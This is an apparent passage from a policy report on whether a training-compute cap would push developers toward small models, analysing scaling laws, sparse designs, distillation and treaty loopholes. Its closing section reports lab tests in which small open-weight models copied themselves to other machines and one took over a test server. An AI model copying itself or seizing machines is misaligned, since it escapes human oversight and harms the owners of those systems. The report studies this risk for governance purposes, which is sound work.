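Sparse designs would become more valuable under the cap, because only active parameters count towards it. However, Epoch notes that a sparse model usually performs worse than a dense one with the same total number of parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3.8 billion parameters per token, so a developer could train a model of that design on about 44 trillion tokens without passing 10^24 FLOP. The limit for a dense model with 27 billion parameters is about 6 trillion tokens.

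Quantisation would also continue, because the simplest methods only round the weights after training. However, most of the benefit has already been gained, since models lose much more quality below 4 bits per weight. Methods that adjust the weights to suit the rounding would count as training under MIRI's draft.

A cap on training would not stop consumer hardware from improving either. The move from 24 GB to 32 GB cards raised Epoch's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters. In 2026, though, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and pushed up computer prices. The shortage makes a new home machine more expensive but doesn't affect the cards people already own. It is a bigger obstacle to running very large models at home than to running compact ones.

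### A fixed cap and improving methods

The lag of 6 to 12 months comes from a period when developers kept training larger and better models. Under a cap, they could not keep doing this, so the lag would no longer predict when a given ability reaches home computers. Small models could still catch up with the best existing ones, but developers would need better methods to go beyond those.

If the training compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, then after t years it is

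C(t) = C(0) ÷ 3^t

Abilities that now need more compute than the cap allows would therefore come within it over time, and training could eventually move to a home computer. At full speed, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. If a home card manages a fifth of that, then in about four and a half years, a year on one card would be enough to train an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today. A real training run would not reach full speed, so the wait would be somewhat longer, but using several cards would shorten it.

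Running the model at home could become possible sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 100 times as many parameters as a model that fits comfortably on one card. If the model size needed for its abilities fell tenfold a year, as Puri's figures suggest, a model with those abilities would fit on one card in two years. At threefold a year, it would take just over four. Kimi K3.1 Pro's factual knowledge would probably still not fit.

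All these dates depend on a rate that is not well known. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate much higher than threefold. One critic replied that the method's individual results ranged from about 1.15 to over 19,000 and seemed to depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. Threefold is the safer basis for planning, but it too comes from years without a cap, and progress might slow if researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs.

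### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into training methods to slow this process. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take over eleven years instead of four. The same cap would therefore stay useful for much longer.

Such restrictions would be hard to enforce. A few people running small experiments may be able to develop a new training method without the many chips and large amounts of electricity that large training runs need. The draft allows 10^22 FLOP without permission, which is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens and so test many ideas seriously. Inspectors who monitor data centres would not see this work.

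Imperfect enforcement can still help. Researchers can see the value of some improvements only in large training runs, where inspectors would be present. A ban could also stop the largest AI companies from employing hundreds of people to look for better methods and discourage everyone else from publishing them. Secret research by small groups would probably be slower than open research by a whole industry.

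The restrictions would also take effect only gradually, because many useful methods are already public. No agreement can withdraw published research on sparse designs, quantisation or reasoning training, and developers could keep combining these methods and applying them to better data.

A ban on this research would also do a lot of harm to ordinary users, because research that lets a dangerous model run on a home graphics card also makes medical software cheaper and lets people keep private data on their own computers. The ban would have to separate forbidden work on AI training from permitted work in statistics, data compression and computer science, and a broad definition would prohibit a lot of harmless research.

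Governments could instead lower the cap each year, but to offset a threefold improvement they would have to cut it by two-thirds every time, which would soon affect ordinary computing. Puri found that common tasks such as protein-structure prediction and training recommendation systems already take more computation than any of the harmful campaigns in the study, so limits low enough to stop those campaigns would disrupt a great deal of legitimate work.

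## Would a training-compute cap push developers toward smaller models?

A developer under a cap has to divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. A low cap makes the best conventional model smaller, though under MIRI's cap that model is still too big for a home graphics card. But a cap also favours designs that use little computation and a lot of memory, which are harder to run at home.

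### The best size for a given budget

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, or one to two tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was a good use of compute by training over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. For every budget, prediction error plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models lacked the capacity to learn from all their data and the largest were trained on too little. The lowest points of the curves showed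 that, as budgets increase, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and Gopher scored 60.0% with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. With D = 20N, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 120N², so the best size is

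N ≈ √(C ÷ 120)

This gives a best model size of 29 billion parameters at 10^23 FLOP, 91 billion at 10^24 and 289 billion at 10^25. Lowering the cap a hundredfold makes the best model only ten times smaller, because the amount of training data also falls tenfold.

A cap limits the size of dense models. But at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the weights of the best dense model take up about 46 GB at 4 bits, more than the 32 GB on the largest consumer cards. Epoch AI estimated that such a card can hold about 40 billion parameters. The cap would have to be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's figure, for the best dense model to fit.

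The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that they might be overestimating the best size for large budgets, and one of their methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter, or a model of 49 billion parameters at MIRI's cap. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced that result to fitting software that had stopped too early, and got about 20 again when they refitted the formula. They also cite evidence that high-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter. At ten tokens per parameter, the best model under MIRI's cap would have 129 billion parameters. Even the 49-billion-parameter model is slightly too big for one card.

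### What it costs to stay small

A developer could still choose a smaller model and train it for longer. With 10^24 FLOP, a 27-billion-parameter model can train on 6.2 trillion tokens, while one with 91 billion parameters can train on only 1.8 trillion. The corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much worse the smaller model would be:

L = 1.8172 + 482 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085 ÷ D^0.3658

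L is the prediction error per token, measured in nats, a unit of information. The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. Compute is split optimally between size and data when shifting a little from one to the other would raise one error as much as it lowers the other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of training tokens to parameters from this condition. The ratio hardly changes with the compute budget because the two exponents are nearly equal.

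For the larger model, the two terms are 0.074 and 0.068, so the total error is 1.960. For the smaller one, they are 0.114 and 0.044, and the total is 1.974. Because error falls slowly as compute grows, this difference of 0.015 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. A model with the best split would need only about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to match the 27-billion-parameter model. Choosing the smaller size therefore wastes about two-fifths of the budget, a 1.7-fold loss of effective compute. For a 40-billion-parameter model, the loss is about 1.3-fold.

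This calculation is only an illustration. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed their data from a published graph of small models from 2022, and the uncertainty in one of their coefficients is more than half its value. With the original formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the two models' predicted performance is almost equal. Neither formula predicts that a developer would give up a great deal of performance by staying on one card at this cap.

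At higher caps the price rises quickly:

| Cap | Best dense size | Tokens available to a 27-billion-parameter model | Effective compute lost by choosing 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 0.6 trillion | almost none |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 6.2 trillion | 1.7-fold |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 62 trillion | 6.6-fold |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 6,200 trillion | over 300-fold |

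Training the model in the last row would take far more text than anyone has collected, and no amount of text would close the gap. According to the corrected formula, a dense 27-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would only match a well-proportioned model trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

These numbers support part of the objection to a cap. Under a low cap, the best model that fits on one card is nearly as good as the best dense model of any size, so a developer gives up little by choosing it. But the numbers don't support the claim that scarce training compute makes long training runs on small models attractive. Overtraining wastes the training compute that a cap makes scarce, so a developer who overtrains a small model must have another reason to do so.

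### Why developers overtrain anyway

The cost of inference gives developers a reason to train smaller models on more data than the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, or 889 per parameter. These are about 14 and 44 times the recommended ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples, but it describes 290 and 889 as multiples of the recommended ratio when they are the ratios themselves.

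Roberts and colleagues studied how developers should train a model that will attempt each problem many times. They set separate budgets for training, 6ND, and inference, 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts. With the same inference budget, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. They added a term for k to the error formula and looked for the best model size. The set-up fits a training cap well, because the cap would fix the training budget while the developer's own money would limit inference.

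They fitted their formulas to 106 versions of models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. At 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, small overtrained models beat the compute-optimal ones on all eight tasks. A 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter correctly guessed the last word of a passage 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters. After fine-tuning, the best number of tokens per parameter was somewhat lower but still far above 20.

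The comparison heavily favors small models because the 37-million-parameter model had 27 attempts, the larger one had two, and a single correct attempt counted as success. This is fair when the answers can be checked, for example with software tests, but it means less to a user who needs one reliable answer. Both models scored close to zero on some of the tasks. The forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP, almost 400,000 times the compute of the largest run in the experiment. Companies already overtrain, so the predicted shift toward smaller models is probably right, but these results don't show how far the best size would shift at 10^24 FLOP.

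In the simpler of the two formulas, the incentive to use small models also weakens as the inference budget grows, because even a large model can then make many attempts. Roberts and colleagues found their recommendations fairly stable across the budgets they tried. Still, a company that moves money from training to inference because of a cap would not necessarily want a smaller model.

More importantly for the objection, the inference budget in this study counts arithmetic and ignores memory. All the models were dense, so doing less arithmetic per token required fewer parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token, so a developer can cut the arithmetic while keeping or increasing the total number of parameters. Extra memory is a small expense for a company with thousands of simultaneous users, because they all share one set of weights. Such a company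 has a strong reason to limit active parameters but much less reason to make the model fit on a home graphics card.

### The pull toward sparse models

A sparse model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, tested how sparse a model should be when the training budget is fixed. They trained mixture-of-experts models with different total sizes and different shares of inactive experts, then fitted a surface to the resulting errors. At every budget they tried, the error kept falling as the models became sparser. The best sparse models had more parameters than the best dense ones but used fewer of them for each token. Each token therefore takes less arithmetic, so the same budget covers more text, while the additional experts give the model more room to store what it learns.

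The main charts assume a budget of 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of MIRI's cap. The study also doesn't account for memory use or moving data between chips. When Abnar and colleagues held the total number of parameters constant, making a small model too sparse made it worse, because it did too little computation per token. A developer aiming at a single card therefore can't make its model as sparse as a developer with a data centre can.

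In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found the same pattern at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of FLOP, their formula predicts that error keeps falling as the share of inactive parameters rises to 98.5%, the highest they tested.

They also explain why developers don't make models this sparse today. In a sparse model, chips wait while tokens travel between experts spread over many machines. By their estimate, on 512 GPUs the sparsest design needs 1.7 times as much chip time per useful operation as the densest. Developers pay for chip time, so the best model for a given amount of money is less sparse than the best model for a given number of FLOP. In one example, with 32 GPUs for five days, a less sparse design had a predicted error 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one, which is twice the gap between the 27- and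 91-billion-parameter models above.

A cap would change this calculation because it limits operations, not chip time. A chip waiting for data costs money but uses none of the allowance. A run at MIRI's cap costs around a million dollars, so a 1.7-fold increase would add about $700,000, which a large AI company would readily pay for a better model. Developers under a cap would therefore have good reason to make their models sparser than they do now, with more total parameters.

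A cap would also discourage looping, a memory-saving design examined in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026). A looped model passes each token through the same weights several times, so it behaves as if it had more parameters than it stores. That would suit a home graphics card, but each pass requires more computation. In one comparison, two passes gave a lower predicted error than one but took twice the training compute. The benefit also levels off after several passes. Under a cap, a developer who used looping would have to train on fewer tokens or make the model smaller.

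### How large could a sparse model be under a cap?

Abnar and colleagues found that sparse models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same prediction error. They suggested that the sparse models did too little arithmetic per token, and that letting a model write out its reasoning might make up for this.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics. The researchers trained models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer, all on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the training error and improved scores on factual questions, but scores on school mathematics problems rose and then fell. Results were best at around 20 tokens per *total* parameter. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the effect, which counts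 against the remedy that Abnar and colleagues suggested.

That result gives a rough upper limit on how large a sparse model should be if it has to reason well. If 4% of the parameters are active, as in Kimi K3, and the model is trained on 20 tokens per total parameter, a budget of 10^24 FLOP gives a model with about 456 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, trained on 9 trillion tokens. That is five times as many parameters as the best dense model under the same cap. At 4 bits, its weights would need 228 GB, more than seven RTX 5090s can hold. The estimate extrapolates a long way from results on small models, so the true limit could easily be half or twice as large.

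The cap would still rule out any useful model the size of Kimi K3. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 could train on only 1.6 trillion tokens, or less than one for each of its 2.8 trillion total parameters.

A home user might also be able to run a 456-billion-parameter model. It would need about as much memory as the compressed version of Kimi K2.5 that Unsloth expects to run slowly on a computer with one graphics card and 256 GB of system memory, though few home computers have that much.

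### Which of today's small models would a cap rule out?

Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, is a good test because the company published the amount of training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of about 36 trillion tokens, with models of every size trained on more than 30 trillion in the first stage alone. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists the sparse 30-billion-parameter model as having 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters. The table estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, using 36 trillion tokens for every model, and excludes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

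| Model | Active parameters | Training compute | Weights at 4 bits | Under a 10^24 FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.9 × 10^24 | 2 GB | allowed |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4 GB | forbidden |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7 GB | forbidden |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 16 GB | forbidden |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 0.7 × 10^24 | 15 GB | allowed |
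| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 118 GB | forbidden |

MIRI's cap would have prevented Alibaba from training three of these compact models as it did, including one with only 8 billion parameters. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, can have at most about 4.6 billion parameters under the cap. If Alibaba's later 27-billion-parameter dense models were trained on as much text, each took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost six times the limit. A sparse model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones would stay within the cap, taking about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the same amount of text. With 3.8 billion active parameters, as in Qwen4-35B-A3B, it would take 8.2 × 10^23.

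Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Alibaba could still train a dense 27-billion-parameter model, but on 6.2 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, this would reduce quality about as much as a 2.2-fold cut in effective compute. By the same formula, the version trained on 36 trillion tokens has a slightly lower error (1.954) than the best dense model of any size under the cap (1.960). With the same training methods, the cap would therefore make the best dense model for a home graphics card worse than it is today.

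Sparse compact models would lose much less. Alibaba found that its Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as dense ones with five times as many active parameters. By that ratio, Qwen3-30B-A3B is roughly equal to a dense model with 16 billion parameters, which would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data. This is the company's own comparison. The ratio may also differ for the final models, because after the main training the smaller Qwen3 models were trained on the outputs of larger ones.

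This is the best evidence for the objection's first step. A model like Qwen3-30B-A3B stays within a strict cap, runs on one home graphics card and loses little capability by being small. But Alibaba built it when no cap applied, because it is cheap to run. A cap would make such models more common relative to dense ones of the same size, but would not necessarily make the best of them more capable.

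People could also keep using existing compact models. MIRI's draft allows 10^23 FLOP of further training, enough to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 620 billion more tokens.

### Which incentive would win?

Under the plans with caps of 10^27 FLOP, neither incentive would matter for small models. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would use less than 1% of the cap, so developers would keep overtraining small models. Even at 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, every Qwen3 model would be legal, and a developer could train a dense model of up to 46 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens.

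At MIRI's cap, whether a developer would choose a smaller model depends on how it makes money. A company that sells access to a model in its own data centre wants the best model it can train under the cap, and can serve many customers from the same memory. It would probably build a sparse model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A company whose customers run its model on their own laptops needs one that fits in a laptop's memory. It would build something like Qwen4-35B-A3B, or accept the worse performance of a smaller dense model.

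One company could train both large and small models, since the cap applies to each training run separately and a run costs only around a million dollars. Alibaba already releases families of models at different sizes. A cap therefore doesn't force developers to abandon large models for small ones.

Two other rules in the draft favour models with few active parameters, whatever their total number of parameters. Scher and colleagues apply the same 10^23 FLOP limit to training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. Within that limit, a model with 3 billion active parameters could train on nine times as many tokens as a dense one with 27 billion. The draft also counts each low-precision operation as at least one full operation, so developers could not get around the limit on either stage of training by using a less precise number format.

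The draft's rule on monitoring chip clusters disadvantages very large models because its limits cover memory as well as speed. Customers could not run a model larger than 1,280 GB, the memory of sixteen H100s, on their own accelerators without inspection. The 456-billion-parameter example would be well below that limit at 4 bits per parameter, so the rule would matter more for older, very large models such as Kimi K3 than for new models trained under the cap.

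The agreement's technical body would keep the list of approved training methods, and it could influence model size more directly because the draft's definition of methods includes model architectures. If it left sparse designs off the list, the best permitted model would have about 91 billion parameters, and developers would gain little from building a model too large for a home graphics card. A regulator worried about compact models would do better to approve sparse designs, though this would also make models trained under the cap more capable.

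The draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which developers need no permission, creates the strongest incentive to train small models. The best dense model at that budget has about 9 billion parameters and takes up less than 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A sparse model with 4% of its parameters active would have about 46 billion in total and take up 23 GB, which still fits on an RTX 5090. Anyone who wanted to avoid inspectors would therefore almost certainly end up with a model that runs on one consumer card. Scher and colleagues consider models trained at this scale harmless so far, but they warn that better training methods could change that.

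## Would developers under a cap distil small models from larger ones?

Developers already make many compact models by distillation, training a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". A cap would make distillation more attractive, because a student benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, and some existing teachers were trained with far more than the cap would allow. New teachers would be much less useful because they would also have to stay under the cap. If their training counted against the student's allowance, the developer would do better to spend that compute on training the student directly.

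### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a passage and is then adjusted using the one that did. If the passage is "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup", training raises the probability of "cup" and lowers the rest, treating "mug" as just as wrong as "Tuesday".

A teacher provides more information. It reads the same passage and might give 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". The developer then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeats this for each token of the training text. The quantity to minimise at each position is

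loss = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

Here p_T(a) is the probability the teacher gives to token a, p_S(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with p_T set to 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all the others.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, also tried sharpening or flattening both sets of probabilities before comparing them, but leaving them unchanged worked best. Mixing in some ordinary training made little difference as long as the teacher's share was above half.

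This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which anyone can compute from an open-weight model. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, saving all of them would take 129 kB per position, or 260 petabytes for two trillion positions. Saving only the 128 largest probabilities at each position raised the student's error by 0.11 nats, but giving ordinary training a 30% share brought it back to within 0.01 nats. A developer can therefore run a teacher once, save a small part of its output and train many students on it.

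The other method needs only the teacher's written outputs. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, usually with its reasoning written out, and trains the student on the resulting text in the ordinary way. The text contains the token the teacher chose at each step but not the probabilities it gave to other tokens. DeepSeek used this method to make small reasoning models from R1. Busbridge and colleagues did not test it. They expect their main findings to apply to it, but say they can't be sure.

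Developers can often get only written outputs from a closed model, and many use them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own models on the output of leading American ones, partly to make up for restrictions on chips. A training cap would also make compute scarce, so it would probably encourage the same behaviour.

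### When does a teacher help?

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of experiments they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes at several compute budgets. In another they held the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data. They found that the teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on its prediction error, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly were equally good if their errors were the same.

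They then fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. It starts from the error a student would have after ordinary training, which they estimated from 73 other runs:

L_O = 1.220 + (3355 ÷ N^0.408 + 18186 ÷ D^0.431)^0.452

N is the student's number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. After distillation from a teacher with error L_T, the student's error is

L_S = L_T + g × (2243 ÷ N^0.321 + 24181 ÷ D^0.637)^0.764

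g = L_T^−2.549 × [1 + (L_T ÷ 1.315 L_O)^11.1]^−47

The student's error is thus the teacher's error plus a gap, which shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more tokens. The factor g compares the teacher with what the student could have learned alone. The further ahead the teacher is, the larger g is and the wider the gap.

Past a certain point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in their experiments and explain it with a simplified mathematical model, in which part of a very capable teacher's output encodes patterns that the student is too small to represent. This weakens the signal about patterns the student could have learned. When they trained small networks on an artificial puzzle, a medium-sized student also improved at first and then got worse as the teacher grew.

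Given enough real text, ordinary training also catches up with distillation, and overtakes it if the teacher was badly chosen. Distillation helps a student model learn faster, but it doesn't increase what a model of that size can represent. The compute needed to catch up grows with the student's size.

Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training below that level if the teacher already existed or had other uses, such as teaching many students or serving customers. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always did at least as well.

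### Three ways of counting the teacher's compute

How useful distillation would be under a cap depends on what counts towards the limit. With a teacher of N_T parameters trained on D_T tokens, the total is roughly

C = 6ND + 2N_T D + 6N_T D_T

The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's text, and to train the teacher. The table applies the formulas of Busbridge and colleagues to a 27-billion-parameter student under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

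| What counts towards the cap | Teacher | Student's training tokens | Student's predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | none | 6.2 trillion | 1.747 |
| Only the student's training | new, 10^24 FLOP | 6.2 trillion | 1.755 |
| Teacher and student together | new, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 trillion | 1.790 |
| Old teachers exempt | old, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 trillion | 1.731 |
| Old teachers exempt, but running them counts | old, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 trillion | 1.746 |

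These errors are not comparable with those in the previous section, which came from different text. They are also extrapolated well beyond the experiments, although Busbridge and colleagues also extrapolate, to students with 30 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens. Their formula is accurate to about 1%, or 0.017 nats here, and only the penalty for counting teacher and student together is clearly larger than that.

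**Only the student's compute counts.** The teacher may also use the full cap in its own training run. By the fitted law, the best such teacher has about 106 billion parameters and an error of 1.711. This is too close to the error the student could reach without a teacher for distillation to help. The teacher would help a student trained on less than about 3 trillion tokens, the amount that takes half the cap.

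The benefit is larger for small training runs. A student with 8 billion parameters can train on 208 billion tokens within 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no permission. Using this teacher would lower the student's predicted error from 1.981 to 1.933, the same improvement as using 2.3 times the compute in ordinary training. But running the teacher on those tokens takes another 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the whole project would need permission if the teacher's compute counted towards the limit.

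**Teacher and student both count toward the cap.** Suppose the developer uses half the cap to train a teacher with 74 billion parameters. The other half must cover training the student and running the teacher, so the student gets about a quarter as many tokens as it would in ordinary training. The student is no better than an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so three-quarters of the compute is wasted. Spreading the teacher's training compute over ten students would lower each one's error only to about 1.780. Under this rule, a developer who wants one good compact model has no reason to distil it from a new teacher.

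**Teachers trained before the cap are exempt.** The example assumes a teacher as good as the best model that 2 × 10^25 FLOP can produce. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would take about that much compute to train on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did. The student's predicted error equals that of a same-sized model trained without distillation using 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, over twice the cap. If the compute for running the teacher counts toward the cap, the student can train on less than half as many tokens and the gain disappears.

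Exempting old teachers is therefore the rule most favourable to distillation, and for a model of this size it would have about the same effect as doubling the compute limit. The gain is larger with a smaller budget. At 10^23 FLOP, using the same teacher would help as much as almost tripling the student's compute.

### The limit on further training of existing models

Scher and colleagues set a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but an agreement can prevent large changes to them.

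In distillation, this limit applies to an old model only when it is the student, because the teacher's weights don't change. A developer could therefore train a new student from scratch under the full 10^24 FLOP limit, using an old model as its teacher. Having the old model write text in advance would not count as training under the draft's definition, because it doesn't optimise any parameters. It is less clear whether running the teacher alongside the student during training would count, and the last two rows of the table show how much depends on the answer.

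An existing compact model may be a better student than a new one, since it may already have had more training than the cap allows. Training it to reason like a larger model could take very little compute. Generating a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each with K3, for example, would take about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and training an existing 27-billion-parameter model on all of them would take another 1.6 × 10^21. The total is less than 4% of the limit on further training, and the developer would not need permission because it is under 10^22 FLOP.

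Two other rules in the draft could restrict distillation. The first is a list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which covers ways of generating data as well as training algorithms. The agreement's technical body could leave distillation off this list. The second is the inspectors' review of code and data, which they could use to enforce that exclusion. Neither rule would affect the small project just described.

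The other rule is the memory limit on unmonitored clusters. K3's weight file exceeds it, so a developer would have to run K3 in a monitored facility or accept a slower machine or a more compressed copy. But GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, takes up less than 400 GB at 4 bits, so a developer could easily run it as a teacher on an unmonitored cluster.

### Could the rules count a teacher's compute?

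Lawyers and researchers have considered the same problem for existing thresholds, which impose extra duties rather than banning anything. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two ways for a developer to stay under a threshold by reusing models. It could distil a model that is itself below the threshold and get the abilities of one above it. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. The success of the second method would depend on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

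They found that neither the EU's AI Act nor the since-revoked 2023 US executive order dealt with model reuse. However, a recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute. The compute a teacher model uses to generate training text would therefore probably count in the EU, while the compute used to train the teacher would not.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first is to regulate every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, regardless of how much compute the student used. Under a ban like MIRI's, this would outlaw distilling new models from any existing model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The second is to lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, since they estimate that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

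A tenfold saving looks high as a typical figure. It comes largely from students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot results from another study, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving. That is close to the two- to threefold savings that Busbridge and colleagues' law gives for a 27-billion-parameter student with a strong old teacher.

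Still, a tenfold reduction would remove the incentive to distil new models in large training runs. The 27-billion-parameter student would have a predicted error of 1.783 if trained with 10^23 FLOP and the strong old teacher. Ordinary training with the full 10^24 FLOP gives a lower error, 1.747, so a developer who obeyed the rules would choose ordinary training.

Enforcement is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold. MIRI's inspectors would be better placed for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because they could look at the training data. But text from a teacher model can look much like other text, especially if someone has edited it or mixed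 it with human writing.

### The loss of future teachers

A cap would also stop developers from building stronger large models to distil from, which is the best reason to doubt that distillation would make the cap backfire. Without a cap, each new generation of large models can teach the next generation of small ones. Developers under a cap could still distil small models from today's large ones, but later small models would probably be weaker than they would have been without the cap.

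The shortage of better teachers could last for years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today after about 2.7 years. If restrictions on research slowed that to 1.5 times a year, catching up would take over seven years. Until then, the best teachers would be models from before the agreement.

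Many of those already exist, however, and developers have released much stronger ones since Scher and colleagues' count in mid-2025. People around the world have downloaded the weights of the open models, and no agreement could recall every copy. Developers could also keep training small models on the written answers of closed ones for as long as the owners sell access.

Today's compact models have probably not learned all they can from these teachers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores nearly twice as high as Qwen4-35B-A3B on the current Artificial Analysis index. Part of that gap comes from factual knowledge that a small model has no room for. But some presumably comes from skills in reasoning and using tools, which developers would have more time to transfer if they could no longer train larger models.

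Stronger teachers might not help compact models much. In the example with 6.2 trillion tokens, the best teacher for the 27-billion-parameter student is about as good as the best model that 2 × 10^25 FLOP can train. A teacher trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP would slightly raise the student's predicted error, from 1.731 to 1.737. If this were the only consideration, losing future teachers would barely affect compact models.

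But this result concerns predicting ordinary web text. Busbridge and colleagues note that their training text is poorly suited to studying reasoning, and most of their models scored close to chance on school mathematics and a broad knowledge exam. A stronger teacher can solve problems that current models can't, and a student may learn something from its written solutions that no existing model could teach. For skills such as completing long tasks without help, future teachers could matter much more than the formula suggests.

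Whether a cap would prevent a dangerous compact model therefore depends partly on what existing large models can do. If an open-weight model can already maintain itself on new machines, developers could try to transfer that skill to a compact model, and a cap on new training would do little to stop them. If no model has the skill yet, the cap would delay the first large model that has it, and any compact model distilled from it. If governments take longer to agree on a cap, developers will have stronger large models to distil from once it is in place.

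## Can models small enough for one GPU copy themselves?

Some can in laboratory tests. Open-weight models with as few as 14 billion parameters have copied themselves to a machine they already had access to. A 27-billion-parameter model has taken over a simple test server and started a working copy there. These tests left out most of what a copy would need to keep running on its own, such as finding suitable machines, paying for them and keeping access to them.

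### Copying to a machine that is already open

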